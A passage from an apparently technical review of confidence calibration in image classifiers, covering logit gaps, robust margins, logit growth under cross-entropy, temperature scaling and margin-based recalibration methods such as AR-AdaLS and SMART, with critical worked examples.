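Even a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 that was badly overconfident overall, with an ECE of 17.5 per cent, was underconfident on the large-gap group. Its overconfidence must therefore have come from images with smaller gaps. This agrees with Qin and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-100. But their most robust group, unlike the large-gap group here, was also overconfident.

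How far these results carry over to robust margins depends on how closely the logit gap tracks those margins. On CIFAR-10, Guo, Tao and colleagues found what they call a strong correlation, 0.68, between the logit gap and the smallest perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's attack. A straight-line fit on the gap therefore explains about 46% of the variation in attack distance, and sorting images by attack distance instead would move many of them into different groups. The transformer results also come from a different dataset, ImageNet, and Ngnawé and colleagues' figures of 0.28 to 0.85 indicate how much the relation can vary even among networks trained for robustness.

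Guo, Tao and colleagues also fitted a temperature as a function of the logit gap, which indirectly shows where confidence needs correcting. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the fitted temperature was close to 1 at small gaps and rose almost linearly with the gap. This does not necessarily contradict Qin and colleagues, even though a high temperature corrects overconfidence and here applies to the easy pictures, because a temperature has little effect on a confidence that is already close to 1. With two classes, a temperature of 1.2 at a gap of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.881 to 0.841, or 4 percentage points, while a temperature of 1.5 at a gap of 8 lowers it by less than half a point. Since the higher temperature can be the smaller correction, the ResNet-50 curve is compatible with overconfidence being greater at small gaps or at large ones. For ViT-B/16 the curve was roughly U-shaped, with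 the lowest temperatures at intermediate gaps. Guo, Tao and colleagues conclude that the relation between logit gap and miscalibration depends on the architecture and the dataset, and leave the reasons to future work.

### Attack distance in vision transformers

The results for ViT-B/16 make it unclear whether a transformer's confidence tracks its attack distance at all. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, on ImageNet. The convolutional networks were overconfident and the transformers were underconfident. If low confidence meant a nearby decision boundary, the transformers should have been easier to attack than the convolutional networks.

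Kim and colleagues started with pictures that the network classified correctly and changed every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raised the loss. They increased the amount until the network's answer changed, so they searched for the decision boundary along only one straight line, fixed by the gradient at the original picture. The boundary appeared to be farther away in the transformers than in the convolutional networks, even though the transformers were less confident. Kim and colleagues conclude that the link between confidence and distance to the boundary, which earlier work had found in several older kinds of network, does not hold for transformers.

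Kim and colleagues then found that the distance depended heavily on how they searched for the boundary. As a picture moved along the straight line, its features in the network's second-to-last layer also moved in a fairly straight line in the convolutional networks, but in the transformers they followed a curve for some pictures. The researchers then added random noise to each picture, with a typical size of 5 per cent of the pixel range for Swin-T, before computing a new direction. For most pictures, they reached the boundary after a much shorter distance. They take this to mean that the boundary had been close and the curvature had hidden it, which would fit the low confidence.

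The measurement doesn't quite support that conclusion. Adding noise changes the picture, so a short distance afterward doesn't prove that the original picture has a small robust margin. The transformers were also more robust under a ten-step attack that computes a new direction at every step, so the straight line was probably not the only reason for their larger distances. Still, the ranking of a transformer's pictures by attack distance could change considerably under another attack. The errors would depend on whether a picture lies in a curved region, so unlike random errors, they could create or hide a pattern.

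Kim and colleagues' distances can't show whether easily attacked pictures are miscalibrated in a transformer, because they cover only correctly classified pictures, for which accuracy is 100 per cent at every distance. Guo, Tao and colleagues included misclassified pictures but sorted by logit gap rather than by distance. Neither group repeated Qin and colleagues' experiment on a transformer. That would mean sorting all test pictures by the distance a strong attack finds and then comparing confidence with accuracy.

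Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of network. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with some components typical of transformers, behaved like the transformers. DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, was underconfident and relatively robust, as expected, but a version trained partly on the outputs of a convolutional network was overconfident and easier to attack. Across these networks, overconfidence went together with short attack distances. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern among the images classified by a single network, but either finding could hold without the other.

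## Why overconfidence gathers near the decision boundary

Qin and colleagues predicted their result, before measuring it, with an argument about the decision boundary. The argument has three premises. Networks are less accurate on pictures close to the boundary. To stay calibrated there, their confidence has to fall as much as their accuracy does. But it falls less, because cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits after a network has fitted its training data. (Qin and colleagues only appeal to the general finding that modern networks are overconfident. The part about logits comes from research on training.)

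The premise that accuracy falls towards the boundary held for all three networks tested, but it depends on the data. Accuracy falls only if the ambiguous or difficult pictures lie near the boundary. In the noisy clusters described earlier, accuracy is 80 per cent at every distance from it.

The premise about calibration is correct for each margin group taken separately, but ordinary calibration is a weaker condition. A network can have an ECE of zero and still be overconfident on images with small margins, because underconfidence on other images can offset this among predictions with the same confidence.

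The premise about logits has the most theory behind it.

### Why the logits keep growing

When a linear classifier with two classes already classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weights changes no prediction but doubles every true-class margin $m$. The cross-entropy on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of weights is best, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights.

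Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

The fixed vector $\hat w$ defines the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets, so the direction of the weights settles while their length grows without limit. This growth is slow. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds about as much length as going from 100 to 1,000. The direction settles because the examples with the smallest margins have the largest losses, and late in training they contribute nearly all of the gradient.

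This growth raises the loss on new data. If an example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, its loss increases in proportion to $\ln t$. One such example in the validation set makes the validation loss rise without limit, even if the error rate is falling. Soudry and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
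|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000 the validation error hardly moved, but the validation loss rose by half.

Guo and colleagues found something similar in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent, while test cross-entropy rose. They also found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Logit growth would explain this, although they do not claim a cause.

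Morosini and colleagues trained networks with a different loss, squared error on the logits, which is lowest when the correct class has a logit of exactly 1 and the others have 0. Increasing the correct logit beyond 1 would raise this loss. With ten classes, those target logits give a confidence of only $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23, and the networks were severely underconfident.

Fully training a network with cross-entropy can leave its logits very far apart. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that, on the training images, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. With ten classes, a gap that large means a confidence above 0.99999.

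The theorem of Soudry and colleagues only partly covers such networks. It extends to several classes, but for a deep network it needs strong conditions: training adjusts only one layer, the loss goes to zero, and the ReLU units eventually stop switching between zero and non-zero output. The optimizer also matters. In their tests, Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, converged to a different direction. Weight decay and early stopping both limit the growth. The evidence for growing logits in ordinary deep networks is therefore mostly experimental, but fairly consistent.

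The logits grow everywhere, so their growth alone doesn't explain why the overconfidence should be greatest near the boundary. Confidence also has to fall near the boundary, however large the weights are, because the two largest logits are equal at the boundary itself and neither class can have more than half the probability there. Larger logits confine this fall to a narrower strip.

### One inflation factor for every input

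Once the direction of a linear classifier's weights has settled, further training multiplies all its logits by nearly the same number. This suggests that a network's logits may be too large by the same factor everywhere, with nothing special happening near the boundary. That would be a simpler explanation than the usual one.

Suppose a two-class network's logits are twice as large as those that would give the exact true probabilities. Doubling the logits squares the odds. A true probability of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, a confidence of 0.845.

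| True probability of the predicted class | Confidence with doubled logits | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 4.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 8.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 14.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 14.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 9.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

The logit difference is doubled in every row, but the effect on confidence varies with distance from the boundary. At the boundary the difference is zero, so doubling it changes nothing. Far from the boundary, accuracy is close to one, and overconfidence can't exceed one minus the accuracy. Overconfidence is greatest in between, reaching 15 percentage points at a true probability of about 0.74.

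In the steep linear network from the earlier test cases, the inputs lie within 0.04 of the boundary and the probabilities are exactly right. Doubling the network's logits leaves every robust margin unchanged. If we then sort the inputs by margin into ten equal groups, the average overconfidence is about 5 points in the least robust group, 15 in the third and 2 in the most robust. Inflating the logits uniformly therefore reproduces most of the pattern that Qin and colleagues found.

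It also yields a least robust group with relatively good calibration, which Qin and colleagues saw only on ImageNet. This account of the exception is derived from the softmax formula, and no measurement supports it. It is compatible with their guess of less overfitting, because weaker inflation of the logits moves the peak in excess confidence away from the boundary. The excess peaks at a true probability of 0.67 if the logits are four times too large, but at 0.80 if they are only 1.25 times too large, so a group close to the boundary is then further from the peak.

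With a thousand classes, though, the excess need not vanish at the boundary. Suppose two classes tie at a true probability of 0.3 each, and the other 998 share the remaining 0.4 equally. Doubling the logits raises the confidence in each of the two from 0.3 to almost 0.5, an excess of 20 points. The derivation therefore explains the ImageNet exception only if, for most pictures near a boundary, two classes hold nearly all the probability. The CIFAR-100 network is also hard to reconcile with the derivation. It was about as accurate as the ImageNet network but had no well-calibrated group at small margins, so its logits would have to be more inflated.

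### Does the pattern survive temperature scaling?

Temperature scaling can distinguish between the two explanations. If a single inflation factor causes all the overconfidence, dividing the logits by that factor removes the overconfidence from every margin group. If networks are especially overconfident near the boundary, the best single temperature leaves them overconfident at small margins and makes them underconfident at large ones. Temperature scaling doesn't change the robust margins, so the test needs no new attacks.

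Qin and colleagues had the necessary data but reported the effect of temperature scaling only for whole test sets. For a Wide ResNet, the ECE fell from 2.5 to 0.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.1 to 4.3 per cent on CIFAR-100. If the inflation were exactly uniform, scaling should leave little more than chance variation, which would contribute well under 4 points on 10,000 images. Something other than a common factor probably affected the CIFAR-100 network's confidence, unless the temperature was badly fitted.

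Other results favour the single factor. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0 per cent to 2.3 per cent. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out nearly equal. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". But a multiplier for each class can't reveal differences between easy and hard pictures of the same class, and errors can cancel within a bin, leaving the ECE near zero.

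*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) examines a classifier that is linear in a set of features, the kind of model for which the theory of logit growth is most exact. At a confidence of 0.75, temperature scaling left a calibration error of about 0.1 per cent. It also removed a peak in the error where the model was just large enough to fit its training data.

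A single temperature can remove the difference between confidence and accuracy even when that difference varies from picture to picture. In the table of doubled logits, it varies from 0 to almost 15 points, and a temperature of 2 removes all of it. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) argues that such variation means one temperature cannot be enough, but that doesn't follow.

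Joy and colleagues also plotted CIFAR-10 pictures in two dimensions and found that those contributing most to the calibration error lay near the edges of their class's cluster, which is consistent with poor calibration near the decision boundary. But they computed each picture's contribution from the accuracy of its confidence bin, so two pictures in the same bin with the same confidence always got the same value. The plot therefore can't show whether pictures near the edge are worse calibrated than equally confident pictures near the centre.

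As described earlier, Guo, Tao and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, although badly overconfident overall, was underconfident on pictures with large logit gaps. This is harder to reconcile with uniform inflation, which multiplies otherwise correct logits by a number above 1. Doing so can only raise the confidence of a prediction, so it can't make any group of pictures underconfident, except by chance.

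*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) comes closest to the deciding test, but sorts pictures by how near they are to other data instead of by robust margin. Most of the 504 ImageNet models had a calibration bias against pictures in sparse regions, and temperature scaling did not remove it. Accuracy on such pictures was 31.67 percentage points lower in the validation set than in the training set, compared with 0.6 points for pictures in dense regions. This supports Qin and colleagues' suspicion that overfitting is involved. Whether the finding applies to robust margins depends on how often pictures in sparse regions are also easy to attack. Qin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that easily attacked examples are often outliers.

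### Overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for some data, no single temperature can calibrate the network. They consider overlapping classes, where some inputs are equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A network that fits its training data perfectly has to be confident about each training example in the overlap, whichever label it happened to get. If the network's outputs change little over short distances, it is just as confident about new inputs nearby, and about half of those predictions are wrong.

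A temperature high enough to correct these predictions also flattens the rest of the network's output. As the temperature rises, the probability of each of the $k$ classes approaches $1/k$, while the correct probabilities in the overlap are one half for each of two classes. Chidambaram and Ge measure the error as the excess of the network's expected cross-entropy over the lowest possible value. If a share $s$ of the inputs of each class lies in an overlap, this excess is at least of the order of $(s - 1/k)\ln k$, even with the best possible temperature. Giving every class equal probability has an excess of at most $\ln k$, so with many classes the scaled network does no better than this uniform guess, up to a constant factor.

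A simple case shows how this could affect margin groups. Suppose half of all pictures lie where the classes overlap, and a network is nearly certain of every prediction, with the same logits in both halves. It classifies half of the overlapping pictures and all of the others correctly, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. The best temperature lowers every confidence to 0.75 and the ECE to zero, but the network is then overconfident by 25 percentage points in the overlap and underconfident by 25 points elsewhere.

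Pictures in the overlap would also tend to have small robust margins. An input can't be farther from the boundary than it is from the nearest training example that the network assigns to another class, and an overlap contains examples of both classes. Memorising labels in overlapping regions could therefore make the network overconfident at small margins in a way that temperature scaling doesn't correct. This link is an inference, because Chidambaram and Ge did not measure robust margins.

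Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They trained networks to separate two overlapping clouds of points in 300 dimensions. As they moved the clouds closer together, the ECE after temperature scaling rose from 0.04 to 0.47. But in a two-class problem, a very high temperature gives both classes a probability of about one half, which brings any network's cross-entropy to about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The reported cross-entropy for the closest clouds was 4.30, so the fitting procedure evidently stopped far from the best temperature.

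Their photograph experiments have the same problem. On CIFAR-100, even without added label noise, the cross-entropy after scaling was 5.50, while equal probabilities for all 100 classes would have given 4.61. Given these figures, the networks seem to have been extremely overconfident, but a single temperature might still have calibrated them.

### The margin theorems

Morosini and colleagues approach the question from the other side, with the theorem that limits the ECE by the true-class margins. Two details complete the proof sketched earlier. For a wrong prediction, the difference between confidence and correctness is the confidence itself, which is one of the probabilities that make up one minus that of the correct class. And averaging over single predictions can't understate the ECE, because errors within a bin can only cancel. The proof gives a limit for the ordinary margin first, and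 then for the worst-case one:

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m(x,y)}\bigr] \;\le\; (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m_\varepsilon(x,y)}\bigr]$$

Using the worst-case margin $m_\varepsilon$ only loosens the bound. If the cat picture's margin of 2 fell to 0.5 under attack, its term in the bound would grow from 0.14 to 0.61. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that robustness to perturbations matters for calibration beyond the ordinary logits. Morosini and colleagues argue informally that it does, because test pictures close to a training picture inherit its margin. In their experiments, however, the radius was about 3 per cent of the pixel range, and two different photographs rarely match that closely at every pixel.

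Each wrong prediction adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged, so the bound for ten classes exceeds 1 and becomes uninformative once the error rate passes about 11 per cent. It is therefore uninformative for the four ordinary ResNet-20 networks that Morosini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which had test errors between 15 and 25 per cent.

The bound is uninformative even for an ideal network. Suppose a two-class network outputs the exact true probability $p$ for its predicted class. With probability $p$ it is right and $e^{-m}$ equals $(1-p)/p$. With probability $1-p$ it is wrong and $e^{-m}$ equals $p/(1-p)$. The average of $e^{-m}$ is therefore $(1-p)+p$, which is 1 for every $p$ below 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the calibration error is at most 1, although it is actually zero.

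The bound also does not show that miscalibration is concentrated near the boundary, because rare, highly confident mistakes far from the boundary contribute most to the average of $e^{-m}$. In the example with doubled logits, this average is 1.8 at a true probability of 0.70, where overconfidence is close to its peak, and 98 at 0.99, where overconfidence is only 1 point.

In full, the two-sided limit for training data that the network classifies without error is

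$$\frac{1}{K}\,\overline{e^{-m}} \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,\overline{e^{-m}}$$

The bar means the average over the training examples. The choice of bins does not affect the ECE here, because accuracy is 1 in every bin. With ten classes and a margin of 5 on every example, the theorem puts the ECE between 0.0007 and 0.061. The upper limit is always $K(K-1)$ times the lower one, a factor of 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

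Accuracy in this case is 1 and confidence can't exceed it, so all the miscalibration is underconfidence, the opposite of the error Qin and colleagues found on test images. Enlarging the logits always reduces this underconfidence, so the same growth that makes a network overconfident on new images brings its training ECE towards zero.

### Calibration and curvature during training

Morosini and colleagues also relate calibration to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the matrix of second derivatives. When a network is nearly certain of an answer, small changes in its logits hardly alter the probabilities, so the loss is nearly flat. This leads to an upper limit on curvature with the same average as before:

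$$\lambda_{\max} \;\le\; 2C_J^2\,(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr]$$

$C_J$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. On perfectly classified training data, this bound and the lower bound on the ECE together show that high curvature implies a high ECE as long as $C_J$ stays moderate, but the converse doesn't follow. Before the network has fitted its data, the theorems give only upper bounds on curvature and the ECE. These bounds share a factor, but the two quantities can still move independently below them.

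ECE and curvature often did move together in the experiments. Morosini and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked both throughout training. On the training data, both started low, rose, peaked at about the same time and fell again. The correlations below are averages over four learning rates.

| Optimizer | ECE and curvature, training data | ECE and curvature, test data |
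|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM, which favours flat regions of the loss | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon, which makes all update directions similar in size | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Any two curves that rise and fall over the same period will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weak evidence that one quantity causes the other. Two of the comparisons also count against curvature as the cause. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level. BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, had a much lower peak in training ECE even though its curvature sometimes rose into the thousands.

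Muon's training ECE fell almost to zero in the small network while its test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of a general difference between training and test data. In their later experiments with ResNet-20, a larger convolutional network, Muon no longer stood out.

| Optimizer | Training ECE | Test ECE | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 | 0.081 | 75.2% |
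| AdamW | 0.000 | 0.061 | 80.7% |
| Muon | 0.003 | 0.065 | 80.3% |
| SAM | 0.006 | 0.020 | 85.0% |

SGD has the largest difference between training and test ECE, and SAM the smallest. SAM is also the most accurate, which leaves it less room for overconfidence.

Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's high test ECE to very large training margins, which they say make the network overconfident on test pictures near the decision boundary. They did not sort the test pictures by distance to the boundary, and scaling up all the logits uniformly would produce the same difference between training and test ECE. Doubling the logits of the cat and fox pictures from the start raises the true-class margin of the correctly classified cat from 2 to 4 and lowers that of the misclassified fox from −1.5 to −3, making the network more confident in both predictions. Once the network has fitted the training set,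 that set contains only cases like the cat, so its ECE falls, whereas a test set also contains cases like the fox.

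## Correcting confidence according to margin

Two methods correct a network's confidence according to a margin. Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS), which Qin and colleagues proposed in the same paper that reported the pattern, uses the robust margin during training. SMART, by Guo, Tao and colleagues, leaves the trained network unchanged and uses the logit gap to choose a temperature for each prediction. Both correct the miscalibration they measure on held-out data, so neither depends on a particular explanation of why miscalibration varies with margin.

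### Label smoothing by attack distance

AR-AdaLS softens the targets of easily attacked training pictures more than those of other pictures, whereas ordinary label smoothing softens all targets equally. Qin and colleagues sorted the training pictures into ten equal groups by attack distance, as they had done with the test pictures, and did the same with a validation set, which the network does not train on.

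Each training group $r$ has its own target probability for the correct class, $\tilde p_r$, which starts at 1. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the algorithm compares mean confidence with accuracy in the validation group of the same rank and adjusts the target:

$$\tilde p_r \;\leftarrow\; \tilde p_r - \alpha\,\bigl(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The label smoothing formula then gives the share of probability that has to move to produce this target:

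$$\varepsilon_r = (1-\tilde p_r)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

Suppose there are ten classes, the step size is 0.05, and a validation group has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.65. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20, so the target for the correct class falls by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, from 1 to 0.99. The smoothing is 0.01 × 10/9, or about 0.011, and each of the nine wrong classes gets a target of about 0.001. If the excess is still 0.20 after the next epoch, the target for the correct class falls to 0.98. In a robust group, where confidence and accuracy nearly agree, this target stays close to 1.

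AR-AdaLS keeps adjusting the target until the network's confidence matches its accuracy on the validation group. The target is not an estimate of that accuracy, and it can settle well above 0.65. If the network becomes underconfident on the group, AR-AdaLS raises the target again, but never above 1. It therefore can't help a network that is underconfident even when trained with ordinary labels, as several of the vision transformers described earlier were.

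In most of the CIFAR experiments, the step size was only 0.005. A constant excess of 0.20 would lower the target by 0.001 per epoch, or by 0.2 over the 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 ResNet-29 training. Small steps also limit the effect of any one measurement, but they don't remove sampling error. The CIFAR-10 validation set for that network had 5,000 images, so each group had 500, and an accuracy of 0.65 measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Because the algorithm uses the same validation images after every epoch, much of this error persists from one epoch to the next.

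Qin and colleagues point out that ranking the training pictures by confidence doesn't work, although it would take much less computation than ranking them by attack distance. A network can overfit until its confidence is close to 100 per cent on nearly every training picture, and the ranking then has little to do with difficulty. Attack distances still differ between those pictures.

The attacks require a lot of computation. Each picture can pass through the network 1,500 times, compared with 200 times during the training of the ResNet-29. The faster version of AR-AdaLS computes all the distances once, by attacking a network of the same architecture already trained with ordinary labels, so its ranking reflects the margins of a different network. The slower version attacks the network in training. Qin and colleagues call this "on the fly", but for the Wide ResNet they recomputed the distances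 only after epochs 65 and 130. They did not run this version on ImageNet because of the computation required.

Neither version needs attacks or groups after training. The trained network classifies a new picture in the ordinary way and has to infer from the picture alone whether its confidence should be modest.

### Results on clean and corrupted pictures

Qin and colleagues compared AR-AdaLS with several alternatives. Ungrouped adaptive label smoothing, or AdaLS, uses the same update but treats the whole training set as one group. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights.

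The corrupted test sets, marked with a C, contain the standard test images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions added at five severity levels. All values are ECE in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
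| AdaLS | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The results in the clean column are for a Wide ResNet with repeated attacks, and those in the corrupted column are for a ResNet-29 and a ResNet-101 with precomputed distances. The fall from 2.49 to 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and the fall from 16.7 to 6.4 on CIFAR-10-C were therefore measured on different models.

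On clean images, AR-AdaLS was the best-calibrated single network on CIFAR-10, although mixup's figure varied by 0.20 between runs and could easily be as good. On CIFAR-100, AR-AdaLS was clearly worse than mixup and about equal to the ensemble. AR-AdaLS hardly changed accuracy, which was 79.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 with and without it.

AdaLS is the most informative comparison because it differs from AR-AdaLS mainly in not using groups. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than ordinary label smoothing with the best fixed value, so automatic adjustment alone brought no gain there. Splitting the data by attack distance halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 and cut it by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was only 0.38 points, and AdaLS varied by 0.31 points between runs. Qin and colleagues also tested different numbers of groups on CIFAR-10, and found that the error dropped sharply as the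 number increased from one and was fairly stable between 10 and 16.

Qin and colleagues explain the gains on corrupted pictures by arguing that easily attacked training pictures tend to be outliers, so a network that learns to be less confident about outliers should also be less confident about damaged pictures. The same reasoning would apply to pictures from new classes, which they tested by showing CIFAR-100 pictures to a network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how well the network separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures using the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. AR-AdaLS reached 0.885, compared with 0.832 for label smoothing and 0.821 for mixup.

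AR-AdaLS also made predictions more stable between training runs. The average variance on CIFAR-10-C was 0.116 with ordinary training, 0.084 with label smoothing and 0.060 with AR-AdaLS. But less extreme probabilities leave less room for variation between runs, so part of this improvement probably comes from lower confidence.

Combining AR-AdaLS with an ensemble can make predictions underconfident. When networks disagree, averaging their predictions lowers confidence, which corrects overconfident networks but makes well-calibrated ones underconfident. An ensemble of five AR-AdaLS networks had an ECE of 5.1 per cent on ImageNet-C, worse than the 4.2 per cent for ordinary networks. Qin and colleagues fixed this by using the averaged predictions to compute the confidence and accuracy in the update, and giving all five networks the same targets. The ECE then fell to 4.0 per cent on ImageNet-C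 and 4.4 per cent on CIFAR-10-C. However, an ensemble of networks with ordinary label smoothing had an ECE of 4.6 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, so most of the result there can be achieved without attack distances.

### What attack distance contributes

The evidence for AR-AdaLS on corrupted images has a gap, because Qin and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling on CIFAR-100-C but not on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

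| Method | ECE on CIFAR-100 | ECE on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Label smoothing | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| AR-AdaLS, precomputed distances | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| AR-AdaLS, repeated attacks | 2.3% | 13.2% |

On the corrupted images, temperature scaling, which fits one number on clean validation data, did as well as the precomputed version of AR-AdaLS and better than label smoothing. Repeated attacks gained one more point but required much more computation. Accuracy on these images was about 52 per cent, and every method left the network strongly miscalibrated. Temperature scaling might well have closed much of the difference on CIFAR-10-C too, where AR-AdaLS looks most impressive.

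Qin and colleagues also did not test any other way of ranking the pictures by difficulty. On average, a network misclassifies easily attacked pictures more often, so ranking by another sign of difficulty might produce similar groups. One such sign is the confidence of a network that did not train on the picture, which avoids the overfitting problem. A researcher could split the training set into five parts and score each part with a network trained on the other four, which would need five extra training runs but no attacks. Using the logit gap on training pictures would take even less computation.

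Repeated attacks work better than precomputed ones, which suggests that a more exact ranking helps, as Qin and colleagues conclude. But repeating the attacks also bases the ranking on the current network, which might improve any measure of difficulty. The experiments therefore support adjusting label smoothing by difficulty, but they do not show whether distance to the decision boundary is the best measure of difficulty.

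### A temperature chosen by the logit gap

SMART (Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature) computes the logit gap $g$ for each prediction, feeds it to a small network that outputs a temperature $T(g)$, and divides all the logits by that temperature. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and 49 parameters, however many classes there are. Its output is always at least 0.1, so the order of the logits and the predicted class never change.

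Guo, Tao and colleagues justify the choice of the gap by asking which temperatures could give a prediction a chosen confidence $p^*$. After division by $T$, each logit distance $d_j$ becomes $d_j/T$, so the temperature has to satisfy

$$\sum_{j \neq c} e^{-d_j/T} = S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{p^*} - 1$$

As with the earlier limits on confidence, the sum lies between $e^{-g/T}$ and $(K-1)e^{-g/T}$. Solving the two inequalities for $T$ gives, for target confidences above one half,

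$$\frac{g}{\ln\bigl((K-1)/S\bigr)} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{g}{\ln(1/S)}$$

For a gap of 3, ten classes and a target confidence of 0.8, $S$ is 0.25, the lower limit is 3/ln 36, or 0.84, and the upper limit is 3/ln 4, or 2.16. The right temperature is near the lower limit if all nine other classes tie for second place, and near the upper limit if eight of them are far below the runner-up. There is no upper limit for targets of one half or less. With two classes, the limits coincide and the gap determines the temperature exactly.

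Guo, Tao and colleagues write that this range narrows as the gap grows. For a fixed target, their formula implies the opposite, because both limits are proportional to the gap and so is the distance between them:

| Logit gap | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2.16 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 4.33 | 2.65 |

The highest temperature is always about 2.6 times the lowest, so the range stays the same in relative terms. It can narrow if the target confidence rises along with the gap. For a gap of 6 and a target of 0.99, the range runs from 0.88 to 1.31. Such a rise may be common in practice, because predictions with larger gaps are usually right more often, but this differs from the paper's claim.

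The gap constrains the temperature less when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes, a gap of 3 and a target confidence of 0.8, the temperature can be anywhere from 0.36 to 2.16, a factor of six.

The argument also assumes a known target confidence, but calibration is difficult because nobody knows how likely a given prediction is to be right. If the target were known, the full set of logits would determine the temperature exactly, so limits would be unnecessary. Guo, Tao and colleagues contrast the gap with the largest logit, which doesn't limit the temperature on its own, but the largest logit was never a plausible guide because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The argument therefore doesn't show that the gap is a good input for recalibration, which has to be tested empirically.

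### Training on a smooth version of ECE

Temperature scaling usually minimises cross-entropy. Guo, Tao and colleagues fit their small network on a smooth approximation of ECE instead. Ordinary ECE is awkward to minimise by gradient descent because a prediction that moves from one bin to the next changes the result abruptly. They therefore let every prediction count towards all 15 bins, with weights that fall off with the distance between its confidence and the centre of the bin. A bin centred 0.05 away gets 61 per cent of the weight of one centred exactly on the confidence, and a bin 0.2 away gets almost none. The loss is then

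$$\sum_b \pi_b\left(\sqrt{(\hat p_b - \hat a_b)^2 + \delta^2} - \delta\right)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the share of the total weight in bin $b$, and $\hat p_b$ and $\hat a_b$ are the weighted mean confidence and accuracy. The square root with $\delta = 0.001$ is almost the same as the absolute difference, but it has no kink at zero. Guo, Tao and colleagues call this objective Charbonnier-SoftECE, after the function that replaces the absolute value.

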